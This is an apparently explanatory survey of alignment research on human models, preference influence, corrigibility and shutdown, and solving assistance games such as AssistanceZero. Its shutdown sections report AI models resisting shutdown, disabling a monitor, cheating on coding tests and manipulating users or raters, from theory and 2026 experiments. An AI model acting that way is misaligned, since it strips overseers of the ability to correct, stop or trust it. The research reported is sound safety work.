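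Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned poorly. For the optimal person, an exact planning algorithm scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, though their detailed results are more mixed. The exact algorithm, which assumed an optimal person, scored at least 87% for all the biased people who made no random errors, but only 9% for two of those who did. So a fixed human model can be the better choice if it is nearly right, but it can also do very badly if it is wrong.

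All of this happened in simulation. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, since someone may be careful with money but reckless on a bicycle. Laidlaw and colleagues later fitted human models to recordings of real players.

A person's bias can even help the assistant learn what they prefer, if the assistant knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the assistant can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals their preference.

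Modellers can also ask for richer feedback. If the student says "I thought this would take two weeks", the theory that they enjoy late nights looks much less likely. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that researchers have already extended Boltzmann rationality from actions to sentences. Language makes the normative assumptions easier to state, but the assistant still needs them. It has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, and it has to know when they are mistaken about themselves, as the student probably will be when they estimate two weeks for the next paper.

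### Preferences that the assistant changes

In the models discussed so far, the person has a fixed reward function for the AI to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and presents a model in which an action can change the person's reward function as well as the state of the world.

In the main example, Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first recommendation is worth −100 by his original preferences, and each later one is worth +100 by his new preferences. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so a recommender that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

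Counting only Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule fails for Derek. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and if he becomes one he will hate it, at −10 per step. An assistant that serves the original Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
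| The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays off |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the final Bob approves |
| The person's at the start | Derek is stuck as an unhappy poet, and early mistakes become permanent |
| Those the person would have had without the assistant | The assistant can't help people improve on these, and harmful influence is still possible |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
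| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait wins, because the loss of trust comes later |
| One set chosen by the designers | The designers have to know which set is right |
| All of them: no version of the person may do worse than with no assistant | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

They suggest that standard RLHF for language models is closest to counting the preferences people have at the end of an interaction, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or persuaded them, their rating reflects that influence.

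Modellers can write down an explicit rule for preference change, but they have to choose it themselves because the mathematics doesn't determine it. If the example involved piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would approve of the influence, even though the numbers would be the same. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the assistant knows exactly how each action changes the person, so better data wouldn't remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

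The last rule in the table seems a sensible default where the stakes are high. It rules out converting Bob and still allows help that every version of him would welcome. But it would also stop a therapist from challenging a client who, for now, doesn't want to change.

### People who want different things

An ordinary assistance game has only one human. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study an assistant that serves several people. The assistant might maximise the sum of their rewards, or the reward of whoever is worst off. Either way, each person's goal now differs from the assistant's, so people may have a reason to mislead it.

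Suppose three flatmates like the heating at 18, 20 and 22 degrees. A thermostat records the temperature each of them chooses and settles on the average, 20. If the third flatmate sets it to 28 during the learning period, the average rises to 22, which is the third flatmate's actual preference. The thermostat's human model assumes the setting is honest, so it infers that this person likes a very warm flat.

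No design removes this problem in general. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards strategic votes, and Fickinger and colleagues show that the result extends to assistants that serve several people. If people care little about their demonstrations compared with what the assistant does afterwards, the only non-random rules that give everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do are those that allow just two outcomes and those that let a single person decide. In a small simulated grid, a human did best by demonstrating honestly when the other human wanted something similar, but by misleading the assistant when their goals had nothing in common.

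Modellers have several replies. One is that demonstrations can burden the person giving them, since the third flatmate has to live at 28 degrees while the thermostat learns. Fickinger and colleagues find that people benefit from misleading the assistant in fewer cases when they receive the results of their own demonstrations. Economists have also designed payment schemes that charge people for the losses their strategies impose on others.

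A better voting rule may help too. Gibbard's theorem covers people who might have any preferences, but flatmates usually prefer temperatures closer to their favourite. If the thermostat chose the middle of the three settings, asking for 28 would still leave it at 20. Most of what a general assistant does has no such natural ordering, so the designers have to decide how much manipulation to accept.

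### Values without a common scale

Even one person may not have a reward function. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function can't represent this, because it ranks every pair of outcomes or makes them exactly equal. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that if Berlin is right, the reward function that the assistant in an assistance game tries to learn doesn't exist. The assistant can be unsure which reward function the human has, but it can't represent the possibility that the human has none.

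Suppose a woman is choosing care for her father. Living at home scores 8 for independence and 3 for safety, and a care home scores 4 and 8. She can't decide. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. But when a new alarm raises the safety score at home to 3.1, she is still torn. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality would take her hesitation to mean that the options are almost equal in value.

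Modellers can give each outcome a list of numbers, or a range, instead of a single number. The assistant can then reject a second care home that scores 3 and 7, because the first is better on both measures, and leave the other two options unranked. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem. When the assistant has to act, it must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, and it can't ask about everything.

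This is true, but postponing the choice is still useful, because an assistant that can identify which choices it can't rank can save its questions for those. An assistant with a single reward function couldn't tell which those are. The argument is also weaker for narrow tasks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts learning a reward function where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, as most are when they pick a route to work. For general assistants, it proposes replacing preferences as the target with standards for each role, agreed on by the people affected, much as we expect certain things of a good doctor. Those standards would sometimes conflict too, so someone would still have to settle the hard cases.

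Spizzirri extends the argument to any fixed description of human values. Users who have grown attached to an assistant may consent to things they would once have refused, so "consent" no longer means what it did when the designers wrote it down. He thinks regular retraining only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", though he concedes that frequent updates can keep the gap between the description and users' values tolerable. He favours systems whose values develop through continual interaction, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this can work.

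### Leaving people out of the model

One proposal is to build AI systems that model people as little as possible, since there are so many ways to get people wrong. A system that designs a battery or searches for a mathematical proof needs to know very little about human psychology. If it never tries to infer people's wishes, it can't misread them, and it is less equipped to manipulate anyone. People can check the battery or the proof without asking whether the system understood them. Spizzirri criticizes fixed goals but thinks they are often good enough for tools with a limited task and outside monitoring.

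Problems arise when such a system interacts with people anyway. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems will affect people's preferences whether or not their designers intend it. They compare ignoring this to trying to make a decision "fair" by hiding a person's race from the algorithm, even though other variables still contain that information. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time can learn to change its users' tastes without any explicit model of taste, because the users are part of the environment it explores during training. Even a recommender that considers only immediate rewards can learn to serve clickbait.

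The proposal therefore makes sense for the battery and the proof, but not for a recommender or a chatbot. A language model learns to predict what people write, so its developers can't easily prevent it from learning about people. If they don't write down a model of the human, the system may still learn one, which will be harder to inspect.

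## Can a formal model say what a correctable AI must do?

An assistance game protects people only if the assistant can learn what they want. Research on corrigibility studies how people could still correct an assistant whose goal may be wrong.

### Five requirements for a button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) begins by listing four things a correctable AI should do. It should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or switch it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Finally, it should preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

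Nobody can prove or test any of this without first saying what counts as manipulation or correction. So they narrowed the problem to a shutdown button and wrote five desiderata for the assistant's reward function:

1. It gives the assistant a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
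4. It gives a reason to build other systems only if those systems also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the assistant pursue its ordinary task.

In their model the assistant acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the assistant acts again. The obvious design pays the task reward if nobody presses and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. At a cost of 1 unit of task reward, the assistant can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected rewards are:

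| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too small, the assistant tries to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is too large, the assistant tries to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 10 works here because it matches the value of the task, but that value changes as the assistant works.

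*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the shutdown reward so that after the button is pressed, the assistant expects the same reward as it would have without the press. Soares and colleagues prove that this assistant shuts down when told to and won't give up reward for either kind of trick in the table. They also found two ways it fails.

Suppose the assistant is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the button takes an extra minute. If it skips this step, it loses shutdown reward, but the compensation exactly offsets the loss. The assistant therefore has no reason to spend the extra minute, so it skips the step, and nobody can stop the machines with the button.

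In the other failure, a coin toss is worth 10 to the assistant on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the assistant could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the compensation for a press after tails would also be 10, and the plan would be worth 10. The assistant acts as if committing to press the button after bad news prevented the bad news.

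They think adding penalties for deception doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant that gains from deceiving people will look for a kind of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They didn't find a design that met all five desiderata, and they left open how much effort an assistant should put into keeping its shutdown mechanism working. The effort shouldn't be unlimited, since the assistant might then check the mechanism forever and do nothing else.

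### The price of patience

These failures all concern assistants that maximise expected reward. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more general results, for a shorter list of requirements. The assistant should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems, which roughly come to this:

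- An assistant that prefers what happens without a press will try to prevent one, and an assistant that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one.
- An assistant that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- The more patient an assistant is, the more it will pay now to influence the button later.

To see the trade-off in the last theorem, suppose an assistant earns 1 unit of reward a day and can block a shutdown that would take away its next ten days of reward. If it discounts each day by half, those ten days are worth just under 1 unit to it now, so it would give up no more than that to block the shutdown. If it discounts by only a tenth, they are worth 5.9. The impatient assistant is safer, but it also wouldn't give up 1 unit today to get 10 units four days later, so it is a poor choice for long projects.

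The first theorem rests on six conditions. Most are familiar principles of rational choice, such as transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). One is specific to this problem: the assistant cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thornley wants designers to use the conditions as a checklist. An assistant that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition in his theorems, so designers can ask of each condition whether they could train a useful assistant to violate it and whether that would help. On a first pass, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

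### Control needs a human who knows when to press

A working button is no use to someone who doesn't realise that anything is wrong. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore define control as a property of the human and the assistant together. It has three parts:

- *Obedience*: if the human asks for a shutdown, the assistant and everything it has created shut down with probability 1.
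- *Vigilance*: the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know and how the assistant behaves, they would expect to be better off with it off.
- *Caution*: shutting down does the human no harm on average.

Caution is needed because an assistant that has made itself essential to a hospital's power supply could be perfectly obedient simply because nobody would dare switch it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the human does not lose on average by having the assistant. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the assistant to stop, and an obedient assistant does. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is harmless.

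Carey and Everitt compare this with an assistant that stops at the right times without being told. Their example is a chatbot that tricks users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops exactly when it should, but if a user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot fails them every time. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are exactly what the assistant needs to remain no worse than a shutdown after such a change of mind, provided the change doesn't make the human less vigilant.

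Their definition still permits some manipulation. An assistant could cure cancer and also talk its user into giving it more computing power, and the user would be right not to switch it off. A bigger problem is that vigilance and caution depend on the human's true reward function. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, which does the task subject to the three conditions, needs that function as an input. They concede that anyone who had it could build an assistant to maximise it instead. The definition is therefore more useful for specifying what an assistant should do than for building one.

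### An assistant with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley's own proposal is to train assistants that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an assistant prefers a good hour's work to a bad one, but has no preference between an hour's work and two hours' work. Since a shutdown shortens the course of events, the assistant has no reason to prevent or cause one. Its lack of preference is like that of the woman in the previous section, who stayed torn between two kinds of care for her father even when one improved slightly, which she would not have done if she had rated them equally.

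Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in 2026 on small agents that collect coins on a grid. An agent can delay its shutdown by moving onto a button. During training, it receives less reward for game lengths it has chosen often, which encourages it to vary the length at random. The researchers scored agents on *neutrality*, which is highest when every length is equally likely, and on *usefulness*, the share of the available coins that an agent collects given the length of its game. Trained agents came close to the maximum on both. Thorstad (2026) describes the experiment and criticises the approach in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

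Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets two coins, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. Both still score 100% for usefulness. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5.

Part of this loss is intended, because Thornley wants to avoid agents that delay their shutdown whenever there are enough coins to collect. The objection is stronger when running for longer is legitimate, as when a research assistant needs another hour and its user would happily agree. Hudson (2026) also argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that such an assistant treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty when it plans for the longer outcome. The grids are also far too simple to show whether a large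 system would carry this pattern of preferences into new situations.

### Putting obedience first

Nayebi gives the assistant five rewards, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights on these rewards must be far enough apart that the lower ones can never outweigh deference. For example, if the task is worth between −10 and +10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can be enough. Acting without waiting for the human would then lose 86 points on deference and gain at most 85 on truthfulness, side effects and the task.

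Nayebi proves that in a single round this assistant always waits and never lies, regardless of what each player can see or how often the human errs. In the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues, the best assistant sometimes ran code without asking, whereas Nayebi's would always ask and could also tell the human which kind of code it had written. He extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to copies the assistant makes of itself, with a limit on the probability of a violation.

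The proof that the assistant waits is less impressive than it sounds, because the deference reward directly rewards waiting. The hard part is learning the five rewards accurately. For a single round, the theorem covers learned rewards only if the error in their weighted total is small in every possible situation, including those absent from the training data. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the deference reward alone could shift the total by 0.43, and the theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure would then exceed 100%. The single-round version of the reward for keeping the switch usable also penalises any change in the chance that the switch works. The assistant would therefore lose points for repairing a broken switch, even though Soares and colleagues wanted it to make such repairs.

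Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also put obedience first. They begin with a signalling game, in which the assistant learns from the human's choices. Their simulations agree with the earlier result that an assistant defers to a fallible human only if it is uncertain. In 1,000 runs, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred.

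The next case is a person who can't compare two options. Developers who collect ratings for language models usually make raters pick one answer, so a rater who can't compare the two may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The assistant treats this inconsistency as error. If it is also certain about the rater's preferences, it stops deferring, even though the rater is perfectly rational. Letting people say "I can't compare these" removes the problem for rational raters.

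For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues add a bonus for following the instruction. If the assistant can gain at most 10 on a task by ignoring it, a bonus of 15 is large enough for one task but not for three. With no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is safe. So they have the assistant compare options on obedience first and look at the task only to break ties. ("Non-Archimedean" describes scales like this, on which no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one.)

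This satisfies the shutdown requirements in their model, but only because the designers gave obedience top priority. It doesn't rely on incomplete preferences, and for any fixed number of tasks a large enough finite bonus would also work, so "requires" in the title is too strong. Strict priority also brings back the question that Soares and colleagues left open. If another check makes it even slightly more likely that the assistant will shut down correctly, the assistant will prioritize that check over any amount of useful work. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a shutdown instruction is clear and that the surrounding equipment can handle its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They leave how to build such an assistant to future work.

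### Paying the assistant as if it had refused

Hudson's method, which he calls the *corrigibility transformation*, starts with almost any goal and changes how it rewards accepting an update. (A shutdown counts as one kind of update.) The designers first let the assistant refuse updates at no cost, so that it has no reason to go to any trouble to prevent them. They then replace its reward for each action with

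the total it would expect under the original goal if it took that action and refused all updates + a small bonus δ if it accepts them.

Suppose an agent on a grid gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target. On the direct route, it has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown signal. A detour would disable the signal but reduce the agent's reward by 2.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
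|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there and refuses to shut down | 10 | 10 |
| Disables the signal first | 8 | 8, plus δ if it would accept a shutdown |
| Goes straight there and accepts a shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |

The best action is now the one the designers want. The agent also considers only the reward for its current action, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. Hudson proves that the transformed goal performs as well as the original until someone requests an update, and that no other goal that allows updates scores higher when measured by the original goal. The proof covers goals that don't include their own preservation as an end in itself.

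The transformation depends on good predictions of what would happen if the assistant refused an update. To learn to make them, the assistant needs some experience of updates not taking effect. Hudson therefore suggests that, during training, an update the assistant accepts should take effect only some of the time, with a probability that falls as training goes on. The deterrent also works only if preventing an update has some disadvantage for the assistant. If it has none, the transformed goal leaves the assistant indifferent between preventing the update and accepting it. An extension covers new systems that the assistant creates, but it assumes that designers can list the actions that would create an uncorrectable one.

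Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could turn the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. When their instructions described the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1%. They still cheated about nine times in ten, so a model can accept correction without behaving well. Because Hudson changed only the instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether training would give a model such a goal lastingly.

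### Have researchers posed the right problem?

Thorstad mainly objects to using the shutdown problem to argue that AI could destroy humanity. He says the relevant assistant for those arguments is about to cause a catastrophe and has been asked to stop. Thornley's first theorem describes an assistant that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to.

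A request to stop could change an assistant's choice because it is evidence that carrying on would be bad. An assistant that cares about respecting people would also no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button, because tampering would now mean defying them. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that the assistant is badly confused about what people want or cares little about it.

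Thorstad makes a similar objection to a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For each reward function that favours shutting down in a new situation, others that fit the training equally well favour staying on, so a sufficiently patient agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained systems don't generalise like this, and that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

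He is right that neither result shows how likely real systems are to resist. But his first point, that a request is evidence, repeats the off-switch argument and fails for the same reason, since Carey's assistant with the flipped sign would hear the request and carry on. His second point is more promising because developers train language models to follow instructions, but only experiments can show how reliable that training is.

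Thorstad also drops the requirement that an assistant not cause its own shutdown, because an assistant that is about to do serious harm should perhaps shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose building systems whose goal is to be switched off. If such a system worked out how to escape human control, it would use the opportunity to shut itself down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. Researchers still disagree about which desiderata belong on the list, eleven years after the first version.

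### The requirements as tests

A developer can use the desiderata to test a system without adopting any of these designs. In a 2026 study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a set of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested, so some of it was probably confusion about which instruction took priority.

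*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a request to stop into recordings of programming work. The 63,000 tests used six kinds of request at different points in the work, and the models had a way to check who had sent the request. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the type of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller open model, reached 11.7% on one set of tasks. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often to finish the job.

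When the models had no way to check the sender, Fable 5's failure rate on the same tasks rose from 0% to 23%. But stopping too readily is also a fault. Forged requests stopped Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. The original desiderata don't cover forged requests, because Soares and colleagues assumed that only the programmers would press the button. Hudson's definition covers them because it applies only to updates that arrive through designated channels.

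These experiments test some of the desiderata much better than others. ShutdownMod measures whether a model stops when asked, but not whether it tries to prevent the request or builds other systems that won't stop. An assistant that accepts one kind of shutdown also may not accept another. In a model from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), an assistant designed to preserve people's power to act may enable a button that pauses it but not one that destroys it.

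Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience requires a probability of 1, which no test can establish. On recordings of real developers' conversations, four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their tests. Those tests weren't fully independent, but even if they had been, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still be plausible.

Vigilance is the hardest condition to test. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. Researchers could show a second group of people everything the assistant did and see whether that group asks it to stop more often than the original users did. A large difference would suggest that the users didn't know enough to be vigilant, although it wouldn't show whether the assistant had misled them or they weren't paying attention.

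## Can assistance games be solved at a realistic scale?

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals.

### Why exact solutions are hard

Suppose a human wants one of four dishes, and the assistant doesn't know which. The human takes one of three actions, and the assistant replies with one of three of its own. A policy for the human gives an action for each dish, so there are 3⁴ = 81 of them. A policy for the assistant gives a reply to each human action, so there are 3³ = 27. That makes 2,187 pairs, which a computer can check in an instant. With 20 dishes, there are about 94 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the general formula:

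M_H^N × M_A^(M_H)

Here N is the number of goals, and M_H and M_A are the numbers of actions available to the human and the assistant. The formula covers a single exchange, but most tasks require many exchanges.

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that finding the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete, even if the human follows a fixed policy and nothing happens by chance. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists think that no fast algorithm exists for such problems. A huge number of options alone wouldn't show that the problem is hard, since a computer can sort 20 names instantly even though there are more than 10¹⁸ ways to order them. Fern and Tadepalli also describe a more restricted game in which the human can easily ignore an unhelpful action, as when a phone suggests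 the wrong word. Some versions of this game can be solved quickly.

If the human's policy must be solved for along with the AI's, the game belongs to a family of team problems in which each player may know things the other doesn't. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) proves that no algorithm can solve every problem in this family in polynomial time, even with two players. Assistance games are easier because only the human has private information.

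All these results concern the worst case. The games that matter in practice may be easier, and an approximate solution may be good enough.

### A shortcut for small games

The imaginary coordinator from the CIRL paper has to choose among rules that each give the human an action for every possible goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows that a program can skip almost all of them.

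The usual method works backwards from the end of the game, using a calculation called a Bellman update to get the value of each step from the values of the steps that could follow. When the program reaches a step, it already has the assistant's planned response to every human action. The human knows the goal, so the program can work out the human's best action for each goal and discard the others. With four dishes and three actions, it compares three actions for each dish, 12 in all, instead of 81 rules. The resulting policies are still exactly optimal.

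In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. Malik and colleagues also combined the idea with approximate search to solve a game with about ten billion states. The update also works for an imperfect human, such as a Boltzmann-rational one, as long as the modeller can specify how likely the human is to take each action given that action's long-run value.

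In these solutions, the human acts in ways that teach the assistant what the human wants. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the assistant starts by preparing meat. The human then prepares tomatoes if they want soup, but does nothing for a turn if they want a sandwich, because both recipes use bread and preparing it would reveal little about which one they want. This pair of policies always produces the right meal, whereas an assistant that interprets the human as acting alone gets the meal wrong up to half the time.

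The simulated human's behavior affected success more than the assistant's model of the human did. When the human taught the assistant, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if the human also made random errors. When the human acted as if alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if the human also made random errors.

So it matters whether real people teach. In a pilot study, twelve people played two-turn cooking games with a "student" assistant that expected to be taught and an "observer" that didn't. The student did better only in the hardest version, with five recipes, but ten participants preferred the student. Many said they had behaved much the same with both, and one described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. These results are mildly encouraging, but the researchers had told participants which assistant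 was which, and ten of the twelve had a technical background.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues took on a much larger problem in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house they are building. Both the human and the assistant can move around an 11 × 10 × 10 grid and add or remove blocks, but they can't talk. They both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions. The houses are based on ones that people built in an earlier study, so they have regular features, such as walls and roofs, that an assistant can learn to expect. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

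The researchers first trained the assistant with a fixed human model, which turns the game into a POMDP. This problem is in one respect easier than the one Malik and colleagues solved, because the simulated human doesn't plan around what the assistant will learn.

They then tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that plays many games and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house from a visible blueprint, but it barely helped without the blueprint.

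Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a block should be removed. Removing it gains 0.2 points on average but loses a point 40% of the time. The human may also gain or lose a point in the same step, and because they share a score, the assistant can't easily tell whose action was responsible. Games can last 1,500 steps, which adds to the noise. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes are wrong, so the clearest pattern in the reward is that changing blocks loses points, and the assistant learns to do almost nothing.

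One attempt to fix training was to reward the assistant only for its own actions. This helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous". The change removes the shared goal that is central to the design. If ten blocks are left to place, an assistant with a shared reward gets the same reward whoever places them, but one rewarded only for its own blocks loses a chance at reward whenever the human places one. It therefore has an incentive to keep the human from acting.

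### How AssistanceZero works

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the blueprint from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through a tree of possible moves. A chess program knows what each move does and which positions count as a win. In the building game, what happens next depends on the human, and the score depends on the hidden blueprint, so a neural network has to estimate both. The network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

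- The policy head gives a probability to each action the assistant might take.
- The value head estimates the total reward from this point on.
- The goal head gives the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house.
- The human head gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

No computer could store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The goal head instead uses 11,000 numbers, ten for each of the 1,100 places in the grid. These are enough to score an action because the reward counts each block separately. This method would be less suitable for a goal such as a working computer program, where one wrong line can make the rest useless.

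To choose an action during training, the program simulates 100 continuations of the game. In each one, it picks an action for the assistant, draws a reply from the human head, and uses the goal head to estimate the reward. If the goal head gives a 70% chance that a block should be removed, removing it counts as 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The simulation continues until it reaches a position that is new to the search tree, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The program then updates the average result of every action along the way.

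At each position, the simulation picks the action with the highest value of

Q + P × √N ÷ (1 + n).

Q is the action's average result so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability the policy head assigns to it. N is the number of times the search has chosen any action at this position, and n is the number of times it has chosen this action. Suppose N is 16. An action with Q = 0.6, P = 0.3 and n = 9 scores 0.72. Another with Q = 0.5, P = 0.2 and n = 1 scores 0.9, so the search tries it next, even though its results so far are worse. This keeps the search from settling too early on an action that looks good.

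After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy head towards the actions that the search favoured. It adjusts the other three heads towards the rewards received, the actions the human took and the true blueprint, which the researchers have during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated human that imitates real players:

| Assistant | Share of house built by the assistant | Actions by the human | Share of house finished |
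|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO without memory of earlier steps | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| The same, with extra training on which block to place | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

Further tests suggest why AssistanceZero worked. Predicting the blueprint isn't enough by itself, since adding this task to the best version of PPO cut the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. The search seems to matter mostly for training the policy head, because the assistant did just as well when the search was turned off afterward and the policy head chose every action. A version of AssistanceZero without memory was no help.

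### Which simulated human to practise with

The assistant will be useful to real people only if the simulated human behaves enough like them. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to maximise reward, one using PPO with a bonus for varied behaviour, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other using AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people playing 18 games, half played alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. One of these models learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three combined imitation with tree search to look for actions that were both rewarding and typical of people.

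The researchers measured how well each model predicted people's actions and how quickly it built a house. In this table, a lower prediction error is better, and the two imitation models learned from all 18 games:

| Human model | Prediction error for people playing alone | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
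| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The two reward-seeking models were by far the worst at predicting people's actions. If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitation model typically gave a probability of about 15% to what a person did next, while the PPO model gave about 1 in 200,000. One likely reason is that the reward-seeking models build more than twice as much as people do in the first five minutes. Another is that a house can be built in many equally good orders. People vary in the order they use, but a program trained to be efficient may settle on one and treat the rest as very unlikely.

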